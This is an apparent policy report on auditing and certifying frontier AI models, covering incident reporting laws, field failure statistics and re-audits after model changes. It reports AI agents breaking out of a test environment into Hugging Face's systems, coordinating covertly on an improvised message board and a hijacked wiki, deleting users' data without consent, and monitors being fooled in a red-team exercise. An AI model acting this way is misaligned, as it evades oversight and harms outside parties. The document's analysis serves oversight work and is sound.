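A certifier could examine the first two by giving skilled testers time to try to prove the developer wrong. The result would depend on the testers' skill, and McDermid and colleagues doubt how strong a claim of inability can be when nobody fully understands the model. Reliable behaviour is harder to establish, because a model might behave differently when it isn't being tested. McDermid and colleagues consider the appeal to an AI adviser "highly questionable", partly because the adviser and the model may share faults. A certifier should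 probably not accept it as the main argument.

The claims to be certified could come from developers' published frameworks. Sixteen major developers agreed to publish such frameworks after AI summits in the UK and South Korea. Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model may pose greater risk unless the developer takes further measures. A certifier could check whether the company ran its tests, whether the model reached a threshold, and whether the promised measures were in place at release. These questions have fairly definite answers, and a second assessor could review the same records.

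The company would have to clarify what it means by an "incident" before a certifier could assess a release. In the version that McDermid and colleagues examined, one level of protection called for a safety case showing that the number of incidents would stay below a set level. They object that if an incident is a catastrophe, any number above zero seems highly undesirable. The rule makes more sense if an incident means that an attack triggered one of several safeguards.

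The more serious weakness is that the developer sets the standard. McDermid and colleagues compare early versions of Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's frameworks. Both covered cyberattacks, biological threats and models that act autonomously, but only OpenAI's covered persuasion, and only Google DeepMind's covered models that speed up AI research. Certificates for following these frameworks would have looked alike but covered different risks. A developer whose model was about to fail could also raise its threshold and keep the certificate. A certificate would usefully show that a company had kept its promises, but a company that promised less could get one more easily.

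In the chemical plant, the transmitter's buyers decide how much risk to accept, and its maker has to meet their target. But many of the people at risk from a frontier model never chose to use it, so they can't set the target by refusing to buy.

McDermid and colleagues suggest having a separate team of testers write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case, and giving both to a regulator. This would make it harder for a developer to leave out awkward evidence. But the testers and the developer could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether the model was safe enough, so someone would have to set the threshold beforehand.

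An outside body could start with narrow requirements for a deployed system. It might require that ten experienced testers, given 200 hours each, fail to make a named version, with its safeguards on, produce a working cyberattack against a specified target. A second team could repeat the test, but it might get an attack through greater skill or luck even if the first team did nothing wrong. Choosing ten testers and 200 hours would be a judgement about acceptable risk, much like the chemical company's decision to accept one burst in 5,000 years. Because the public bears much of the risk, a government or a standards committee should make that judgement instead of the developer.

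## Could auditors learn enough from failures in use?

Ten testers with 200 hours each can miss weaknesses that millions of users will find, so a certifier would also want to know how a model fails after release. When exida audits Emerson, it reviews how many transmitters the company has shipped and how many have been returned. To do the same kind of review for a frontier model, auditors would need a definition of failure, a way to detect failures, a measure of how much the model has been used, and a requirement that the developer report the failures it finds.

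### What counts as a failure

exida's definition of a dangerous transmitter failure depends on how wrong the reading is, so a failure counts even if the pressure stays low that day and nobody gets hurt. Engineers therefore don't have to wait for explosions to learn how often transmitters fail.

Some model failures are almost as clear. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, records that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent. But an auditor who saw only the deletion command couldn't tell whether anything had gone wrong, because people also ask models to delete things. An explanation of how a toxin works is even harder to judge, since the same text could help a student or a poisoner.

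Laws mostly define a reportable incident by the harm it causes. Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. For auditors, the larger problem is that such a definition excludes failures that did no damage, so if exida used one, it would not count a stuck transmitter unless the vessel burst.

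A certification scheme could instead count every breach of a stated limit, such as an agent acting outside the permission its user gave it, but it would also need rules for what counts as one breach. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to stay inside a test environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the agents carried out thousands of actions over a weekend. Without such rules, one auditor might record the incident as a single failure and another as thousands.

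### Who would notice

Users will probably complain if their database vanishes, but a user who has obtained instructions for a weapon won't report it. Nobody else sees the conversation, so the developer has to find the failure with automated monitors.

Suppose 30 million sessions contain three such failures, and a monitor catches all three but also flags one harmless session in a thousand. Reviewers would have to find the three among about 30,000 flagged sessions, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes per session. The developer could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more failures. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

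Auditors could estimate what share of failures the monitors catch by staging failures without warning the staff who run the monitors. The engineering colleges in Gujarat did something similar when they measured pollution without the auditors' knowledge. If the auditors staged 100 failures and the developer found 60, they could estimate that the monitors catch about 60% of failures of that kind. The estimate wouldn't cover kinds of failure that no auditor had thought to stage.

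### Access to usage logs

Someone may have to read a session to judge whether it went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leave out an agent's browser history and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. In the case of the deleted databases, the chain of thought might show whether the model misread an instruction or disregarded it. But session logs can also contain a patient's questions about an illness or a company's unreleased code, so a developer can't simply hand them over.

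Auditors could write a search, have the developer run it, and receive only the counts and a few sessions with the names removed. They would have to trust the developer to run it honestly. It would be safer for auditors to draw their own random sample of sessions and read it on the developer's premises, much as an accreditor's assessors examine files in a certifier's office.

Auditors would still be unable to examine some sessions. Developers agree with certain business customers not to keep records of their requests. And a developer that publishes a model's weights can't see what people do with their copies, so it doesn't know how often the copies fail or how much people use them.

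If logs are kept, auditors can search them again after a failure shows what to look for, whereas they can't re-examine a transmitter that a plant threw away years ago. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitors, then searched old training records again. It found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their test environments during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the incident. Requiring developers to delete logs quickly would protect users' privacy but prevent searches like this one.

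### What a clean record can prove

A developer knows how many sessions its servers have handled, whereas Emerson has to guess how many of its transmitters are still in service. But a session can be a one-line question or several days of work by an agent, so auditors should count the two kinds separately.

Suppose auditors have checked *N* sessions and found no failures. If each session has the same small chance *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or approximately e^(−*pN*). This falls to 5% when *pN* is about 3. The auditors can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below

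3 ÷ *N*.

To show with 95% confidence that a harm occurs in fewer than one in ten million sessions, auditors need about 30 million sessions without a failure. If they find one failure, they need about 47 million sessions. A large developer could collect that many quickly, so ordinary use can provide good evidence about harms that occur within a single session and that monitors reliably detect.

The same formula works for time. To show with 95% confidence that catastrophes happen less than once per hundred years, auditors need 300 years without one. After one year without a catastrophe, they can conclude with the same confidence only that the rate is below three a year.

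Running more copies of the model doesn't shorten the wait. If 1,000 copies run for 0.3 years without a catastrophe, that is 300 years of operation, enough to show that each copy causes less than one catastrophe per hundred years. But at that rate, 1,000 copies could still cause ten a year.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) showed that testers can't confirm the failure rates required of the most critical software in any practical amount of time. For a limit of one failure per billion hours, typical of critical aircraft systems, the formula above gives three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine.

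Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If assessors begin with no strong opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for ten years without failing has only about an even chance of running for another ten. A much stronger claim requires good evidence beyond the operating record.

### Missed failures, changing use and shared faults

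The limit of 3 ÷ *N* is also too low when monitors miss failures. If they catch only a tenth, 30 million apparently clean sessions show that the failure rate is below one per million, rather than one per ten million. If nobody knows what share they catch, the record doesn't support any limit. A catastrophe is harder to overlook, but investigators may never learn that a model contributed to it. If they traced only half of these catastrophes to the model, auditors would need 600 clean years instead of 300.

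Changes in how people use a model cause a different problem, because they can raise its overall failure rate even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model fails in one of every 10,000 sessions as an agent, and almost never in ordinary chat. If agent sessions make up 0.1% of all sessions, the overall failure rate is about one in ten million. If their share rises to 10%, the rate becomes one in 100,000, a hundred times as high.

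The kind of task can matter just as much. The test that led to the Hugging Face incident contained 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised without permission, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so these numbers can't be applied directly to paying customers' use. But if customers started giving agents more tasks that were close to impossible, auditors would have reason to distrust an earlier clean record.

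To learn enough about catastrophes from failures in use, auditors would need a record covering 300 years in which the model and the world stayed much the same, but Fable 5 changed within about three weeks of its release.

The formula also holds only if sessions fail independently, but copies of one model don't. Suppose a fault appears only when an outside service the model relies on breaks down, which happens on 1% of days. On those days, one session in 1,000 fails, so the average failure rate is one in 100,000. If sessions failed independently, auditors who checked a day with 30 million sessions would expect about 300 failures. Instead, they have a 99% chance of choosing a day with none. They would then conclude that the rate was below one in ten million, when it is a hundred times that limit.

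More sessions on the same day wouldn't reveal the mistake. The auditors would need about 300 days without a failure to rule out a trigger that occurs on 1% of days. A second model would help as a back-up only if the two rarely failed together. Butler and Finelli showed that engineers can't confirm by testing that the two rarely fail together either, because the joint failures they need to rule out are too rare to measure.

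### What developers have to report

Outside auditors also depend on developers to pass on what they find. Several laws now require developers to report serious incidents to a government.

| Rules | Deadline |
|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent |
| New York | 72 hours |
| Illinois | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |
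| EU code of practice for those models | 5 days for cybersecurity breaches; 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for the most severe or widespread incidents |

California's law, usually called SB 53, came first. Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* gives its two deadlines. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for future policy. They say it inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, which also requires audits, but that California still has to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

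In the EU, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, if the model poses what the AI Act calls systemic risk. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes the provision. The code of practice, which developers may choose to sign, sets deadlines in days. The European Commission has also drafted guidance on reporting incidents with high-risk systems, which are AI systems for particular sensitive purposes, such as recruitment. The practical guide *EU AI Act serious incident reporting* lists the deadlines for these systems and notes that a company may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

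A short deadline achieves little if few incidents qualify. According to Booth, California's and New York's laws apply only if an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A model could delete thousands of customers' databases without coming close to either threshold.

A certifier wouldn't automatically see the incident reports. California's law, as published on the legal website Counsel Stack, exempts them from public records requests. State officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must consider trade secrets and security when they do. Private certifiers aren't on that list, so a certification scheme would need to require the developer to send its certifier a copy.

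### How the Hugging Face incident came to light

The main model behind the incident was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often OpenAI's released products fail. It is better evidence of how well a leading developer notices and reports a serious failure.

In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents' activity caused an outage on July 4. The managers who handled it didn't know about the message board, and the tests resumed after repairs.

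Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on July 11. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to the police. It announced the attack on July 16, before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on July 19, eight days after the break-in. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on July 21.

An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company closely monitors agents on its Codex platform but runs models under evaluation on a separate system that is not monitored by default. Detection can also depend on luck. Anthropic disclosed in April that it learned of unauthorised access by an internal deployment of Mythos when the model emailed one of its researchers.

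OpenAI found more failures once it looked for them. In updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations. If an auditor had asked for a list of failures in early July, even an honest company would have provided a much shorter one.

Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published a 91-page analysis on August 26. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from July 7 to July 13. That period covers the break-in but leaves out the signs in May, the alert in June and the discovery on July 19, which would matter most to an auditor assessing OpenAI's monitoring.

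California said the incident fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI afterwards asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). State attorneys general used their own powers to demand information. Alabama's office subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California's later did the same (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

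The EU's rules were broader. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the AI Act and that OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office, but that future incidents may not be reportable. One reason is that the duty to report begins only when a developer places a model on the market, as The Next Web explains in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. An unreleased model could therefore cause an incident that nobody has to report.

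Monitoring failed more completely in the separate case of the German wiki. OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant website for two months in the spring and written about 18,000 posts on it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers brought the case to light, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stayed quiet about it for weeks. OpenAI sent the Commission a report, but the Commission wouldn't say when it arrived. The Next Web points out that nobody had shown that the agents caused measurable harm, and that the EU code sets no clear deadline for reporting that kind of misbehaviour.

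Auditors most need to hear about misbehaviour that causes no harm, the equivalent of the transmitter that sticks on a quiet day. OpenAI has begun to publish some of it, releasing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so competitors need not publish anything similar. A certification scheme could make such reports a condition of the certificate without waiting for legislators to lower their thresholds. The requirement should also cover internal testing, or the certifier would have no right to hear about a case like the one involving Hugging Face.

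### Which harms field data can catch

Field data are well suited to harms that are fairly common, easy to recognise and small enough to tolerate while auditors count them. If a model wrongly deletes files in one of every 100,000 sessions, 30 million sessions will contain about 300 cases. If users report them all, auditors can estimate the rate to within about 12%. Two million sessions before an update and two million after it would usually be enough to show that the rate had doubled. The developer could then correct the fault for everyone.

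Auditors can also use field data to assess rarer harms confined to single sessions, provided they have tested the monitors and can examine the logs. They should be much more cautious with field data on weapons instructions or covert behaviour by an agent. The people and agents involved have reasons to hide what happened, so a lack of recorded incidents may mean only that the monitors missed them.

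A certifier can't wait for catastrophes to learn how likely they are, but it may be able to estimate the risk in parts. The chemical company couldn't run its vessel for 15,000 years to confirm that it bursts less than once in 5,000 years. Its engineers instead estimated how often the pressure would pass the limit and how often the shutdown would then fail, and multiplied the two.

Suppose a developer's logs show ten serious attempts a year to get a model's help with a biological weapon, and a government will accept at most one success per hundred years. The safeguards may then fail in at most one attempt in 1,000. By the same formula as before, testers could support that figure before release with about 3,000 varied attempts that all failed. These tests would be expensive, but waiting for 3,000 attempts in actual use would take about 300 years.

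The calculation assumes that the testers try varied methods, because 3,000 attempts with the same trick would provide little more evidence than one. An attacker might also discover a method that none of the testers knew. If the monitors noticed only a tenth of the real attempts, there would be 100 a year instead of ten, and the testers would need 30,000 failed attempts instead of 3,000. A new model has no logs of its own, so the certifier would have to estimate the number of attempts from earlier models. After release, auditors could compare that estimate with the attempts they actually found. If they found 50 a year instead of ten, the safeguards would have to be five times as reliable to meet the same target.

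## Which changes to a model should trigger a new audit?

When Emerson changes its transmitter, its engineers carry out an impact analysis to decide which tests to repeat. A frontier developer could do the same, but it changes its releases far more often. Also, nobody can trace most of a model's behaviour to particular parts of the model.

### What a change can invalidate

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), sorts changes to AI systems into four groups: changes to the model, the system around it, the safeguards, and the way people oversee it. The table below lists changes that matter for a frontier release. Its last two rows involve no technical change to the release.

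| Change after release | Earlier evidence that may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| New weights | Nearly all tests of what the model can do and how it behaves |
| Fine-tuning (further training of existing weights) | Tests of whether the model refuses dangerous requests, and sometimes tests of its abilities |
| System prompt | Tests of how the product responds, if the new text affects what the model will attempt |
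| Safeguards | Attack tests, and estimates of how much misuse the monitors catch |
| Tools | Tests of the model's abilities, if testers ran them without the new tool |
| Longer context (more text or a longer task at once) | Attack tests with short inputs, and records of agents on short tasks |
| Wider access | Estimates of how many people will try to misuse the model |
| Discoveries by outsiders | Attack tests and ability tests |

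The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. In one of CERRE's examples, a company's HR department uses a vendor-provided setting to lower the shortlist cut-off in an AI system that ranks job applicants. The system's risks may shift even though its code and training data are unchanged. Similarly, a developer could weaken a classifier by changing one number, the score above which it blocks a request. But rewriting half of a system prompt to adjust the model's tone might not affect safety.

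It is harder to judge whether fine-tuning should trigger a new audit. CERRE notes that even routine retraining on new data of the same kind can change how a hiring system performs across demographic groups. A developer that fine-tunes a model to give shorter answers therefore can't assume the model will still refuse the same dangerous requests.

Wider access can raise the risk even if the model and its safeguards stay the same. If the developer in the earlier biological weapon example opened a restricted release to everyone, and serious attempts rose from ten a year to 200, the same safeguards would allow one success every five years instead of one every 100 years.

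Outsiders can also change what the evidence about a model shows. The technique that Amazon's researchers found made earlier tests of Fable 5's safeguards less reassuring, although the model hadn't changed. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how quickly misuse can develop. In August 2025, Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people used its model but closely directed the operations. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. The models may also have improved in those three months, but a risk assessment from August would have been out of date either way.

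The IET recommends reviewing risks regularly because an AI component's behaviour can change when its operating conditions do. It compares these reviews to briefing a work crew on site conditions just before a job, since the same task can be more dangerous on a different day.

Some changes to a model invalidate evidence about another company's product. In CERRE's hospital example, one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses the estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The risk system's supplier recalibrates it on more recent patients, making it more accurate for elderly people. The alarm system may then perform worse, because its supplier tested it with the old risk scores. A shipping company that plans voyages with a frontier model could have the same problem after the developer improves the model. A certification scheme should therefore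 require developers to warn such customers and, where possible, let them keep the old version while they repeat their tests.

### Release dates and audit dates

Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a major frontier model came out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, about three major models would come out between annual audits and about ten between audits three years apart. The computing power used for training was also growing by a factor of four to five a year, which would multiply it by 64 to 125 over three years.

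Developers also make smaller changes between major releases. In August and September 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol, released GPT-6 Astra and extended its safety documentation to always-on agents. Fable 5 received a new classifier after 22 days and had a successor by November. An auditor following the transmitter's three-year schedule could have missed all of these changes.

Audits also take time. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a rapid review, which gives only limited assurance, takes six to eight weeks. If a developer releases a major model every 110 days, such a review would take 38% to 51% of the time until the next release. A full certification would presumably take longer, and the developer might replace the model before the certifier finished.

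However, some evidence stays valid longer than other evidence. Gomez and colleagues, writing about internal audits, expect tests of a model to go out of date fastest, because attackers' methods and the models themselves keep changing. They expect findings about access controls and monitoring to last longer, and findings about who may approve a release to last longest. In other industries, internal auditors typically review high-risk areas every year and low-risk areas every two to three years. By that standard, the transmitter's interval would be at the low-risk end. A certifier could audit a frontier developer's management and monitoring once a year, but would need to repeat tests of the model whenever a relevant change occurred.

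### How laws define a substantial change

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large developer's report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. The Act doesn't define "substantially modified", but each large developer must describe in its published framework how it decides whether a version qualifies.

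The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), but large developers don't need to have this framework until 2028. For that year, "substantial modification" seems to have no definition under Illinois law. A substantial modification also doesn't trigger an audit. From 2028, an outside auditor will check each large developer's compliance once a year. The auditor could find that a developer had ignored its own definition, but a developer with a very narrow definition could follow it and rarely have to report.

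The Act is also unclear about models modified by someone other than the original developer. An earlier version of the bill said the original developer did not count as the developer of the modified version, but whoever modified it did if they met the definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) proposed deleting this passage, and the final Act doesn't contain it. If one company fine-tunes another's downloadable model, the two may disagree about which must report.

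The EU's AI Act defines a "substantial modification", but the definition applies to high-risk systems. A change qualifies if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it either affects compliance or alters the purpose covered by that assessment. Recital 128 of the Act gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

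After such a change, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment. EU product guidance, as summarised by CERRE, lets a manufacturer keep earlier test results for anything the change didn't affect, which is close to an impact analysis. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left the definition and Article 43(4) unchanged. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, high-risk systems must comply from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on their type.

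A new conformity assessment may still involve no outsider, because under the European Commission's *Article 43* providers carry out the assessment themselves for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment. The definition also depends on comparing the changed system with one already assessed for a stated purpose, and CERRE notes that general-purpose systems generally lack such a starting point. The EU's code of practice has a more relevant trigger for the most capable general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must go through its risk management process before a significant update and before a new release.

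### Changes approved in advance

Under Article 43(4), a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn in use does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance and documented it for the initial assessment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with their applications. The plan describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make, how it will test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. In 2020, the agency authorised such a plan for Caption Guidance, AI software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart.

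A frontier developer could write such a plan for its classifiers. The plan might allow retraining a classifier on newly discovered attacks, provided that the new version still blocks at least 99% of a fixed set of older attacks and no more than 2% of harmless requests. The certifier would approve these limits once, and the developer could then update the classifier every week. New model weights are much harder to plan for, because the developer can't list in advance what a more capable model will be able to do.

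CERRE's examples also show two weaknesses of advance approval. First, the update to the hospital's risk system fell within such a plan but could still harm the alarm system, so a plan may need to include tests of products that depend on the model. Second, the provider can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. If a certifier approved a plan for "improvements in performance", the provider could fit almost any change under it.

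### One release under a tiered rule

Suppose a certifier approves a release in January. The certificate covers the weights, the system prompt, two classifiers, a web search tool, and access for paying customers. It makes three claims:

- Ten skilled testers with 200 hours each failed to obtain a working cyberattack.
- Another ten, with the same time, failed to obtain usable instructions for a biological weapon.
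- Agents stayed within their users' permission in a set of test tasks.

For each later change, the developer works out which of these claims it could affect.

| Month | Change | Response |
|---|---|---|
| February | The developer corrects a spelling mistake in the system prompt | Log only |
| March | It installs a faster search tool that should return the same pages | Developer's analysis, with later sampling by auditors |
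| May | It lets agents run code on customers' computers | Targeted re-test of the claims about cyberattacks and permission |
| July | An outside researcher publishes a way past both classifiers | Targeted re-test of the claims about cyberattacks and weapons |
| October | The developer replaces the weights | Full re-audit |

In February, the developer only records the old and new text. In March, it also has to explain why the search tool shouldn't affect any of the claims, and support this with tests. The IET suggests automated tests that check a changed model against the original pass criteria. If the model failed any of them, the change would require a targeted re-test.

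Automated tests wouldn't be enough in May, because the old tests never gave agents access to a customer's computer that they could damage. To recognise such cases, the developer could borrow questions from the European Commission's draft guidance on its cybersecurity law for digital products. As CERRE describes them, the questions are whether a software update creates new ways to attack the product, or makes a known risk more likely or more harmful. An update that lets agents run code on customers' computers clearly does at least one of these.

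The levels matter because expert testing takes a lot of time. Suppose the developer makes 200 changes in a year, of which 150 need only a log entry, 40 need an analysis, eight need a re-test of one attack claim, and two need a full re-audit. If each re-test takes 2,000 hours and each full re-audit takes 4,000, the year's testing takes 24,000 hours. At 1,800 working hours a year, the certifier would need about 13 full-time testers. If every change required a full re-audit, it would need more than 440.

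### Splitting and relabelling changes

Developers could try to keep a large change on the cheaper levels of review by dividing it into small ones. If each of 20 small changes raises attackers' success rate by 5%, none of them looks important, but together they multiply the rate by about 2.7 (1.05²⁰). The developer should therefore compare each new version with the last one the certifier tested, rather than with the previous version. The certifier could also repeat the main tests after a fixed number of months, even if no single change seemed to require it.

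A developer could also describe a major change as a minor one. Illinois bill SB 3444, which is separate from the Act, shows how a rule might encourage this. It would waive some requirements if the developer "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" from a model it had already evaluated. A developer would be less likely to foresee a difference if it looked less carefully for one.

Some triggers should therefore depend on facts an auditor can check, such as new weights, a new tool or a new group of users. A digital fingerprint of the weights file would reveal any replacement, even if the model's name stayed the same. CERRE suggests that regulators publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, and add numerical thresholds where feasible. Such lists will not include new kinds of change. Until the certifier decides how to treat a new kind, the safest default would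 be a targeted re-test.

The rule must also define when a change begins. CERRE describes how developers randomly send some users' requests to a new version while other users stay on the old one. If only a general release counted as a change, a developer could serve an untested version to millions of people by calling it a trial. A scheme could allow small trials but limit how many users they include and how many days they last.

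When a change's level depends on the developer's judgement, the certifier could re-examine a random sample of the developer's analyses. If the developer had set the level too low in four of its 40 analyses, a sample of ten would have a 70% chance of including at least one of them. With only one such mistake, the chance would be 25%, so sampling is better at detecting repeated mistakes than a single one. The sample should include log-only changes, since a developer trying to hide a change would put it in that category. After finding a serious mistake, the certifier could require outside re-tests for all but trivial changes for the next six months.

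### Safety fixes that cannot wait

A strict rule could make a release less safe. Under rules like TÜV Rheinland's, a developer that found a flaw in its safeguards would have to choose between fixing it and keeping its certificate. Requiring approval first would be little better, because it would delay the fix. If Anthropic had needed a six-to-eight-week review before using Fable 5's new classifier, access would have returned in mid- or late August instead of on July 1. Fable 5 was offline, so the delay would mainly have harmed its customers. If the model had still been in use, anyone who knew the technique could have kept using it for those extra weeks.

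Under EU product guidance, some software updates count as maintenance, provided they don't affect compliance. A repair to a failed safeguard may not qualify, since its purpose is to affect compliance.

A certification scheme could let a developer install an urgent fix immediately, provided the developer informs the certifier the same day and the certifier re-tests the release within, say, 14 days. To prevent developers from passing off upgrades as repairs, this exception should cover only changes that restrict the release, such as blocking more requests, removing a tool or suspending some users' access. It should not cover retraining the model, which could alter unrelated behaviour. If a fix requires retraining, the developer could block the dangerous requests at once and wait for a re-test before replacing the weights.

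Even a restriction needs checking afterwards, since it may block harmless requests or stop an agent halfway through a task. But a 14-day deadline is much shorter than the six to eight weeks Gomez and colleagues give for a rapid review. To meet it, the certifier would need testers on call who already had access to the developer's systems.

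## What recurring outside checks do frontier developers already face?

Some frontier developers already give outside testers standing access. Anthropic began giving it to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, in October 2026. In November, OpenAI announced a more restricted arrangement with METR and three other organisations. Both developers acted voluntarily, but Illinois law will require yearly audits from 2028, and the European Commission can already investigate general-purpose models. None of these checks produces a certificate that an assessor could later suspend.

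### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. METR reviewed parts of the February and August 2026 reports. These reviews are probably the closest thing so far to repeated surveillance audits of a frontier developer.

Anthropic's February risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk may still have been low. METR could only publish its opinion, whereas a certification scheme would have given Anthropic a deadline to supply better evidence.

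*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the August report's claim that the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards or the models' training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

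Their reason for agreeing limits how long the conclusion can last. If the risk is low because a model can't do much harm, a more capable successor may be dangerous. Had the reason been proven safeguards, an auditor could at least check that they were still working.

The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication. Reviewers who see only a developer's own account can find weak arguments in it, as these did, but they will struggle to notice an incident that the developer left out, a difficulty PIP's auditors also had with its breast implants.

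METR had much more access for its next review, which it published on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A certification scheme would need a rule for cases where the evidence is unclear and the developer and its auditor disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. The scheme could, for example, require the developer to act as if the model had crossed it.

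This review appeared 113 days after the date of the models it covered. Epoch AI estimated 110 days between major frontier releases, so customers may already be using the next model by the time a careful review of the previous one is published.

### Checking the company instead of the release

METR has also tried assessing several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally during four weeks of that period. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and received non-public information about how staff used them. It considered whether the agents could do serious harm, whether they would try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

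METR's *Progress Report* (2026) was mainly concerned with a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

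Some of the evidence came from an exercise much like the staged failures that auditors could use to test monitors. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model and trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR says that with access, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR therefore thought the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat, because those models did their difficult reasoning in writing. This may change, because frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

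METR concluded from the results that periodically assessing a company is much more promising for misalignment risk than assessing one model at its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case. A model may do damage inside the company long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

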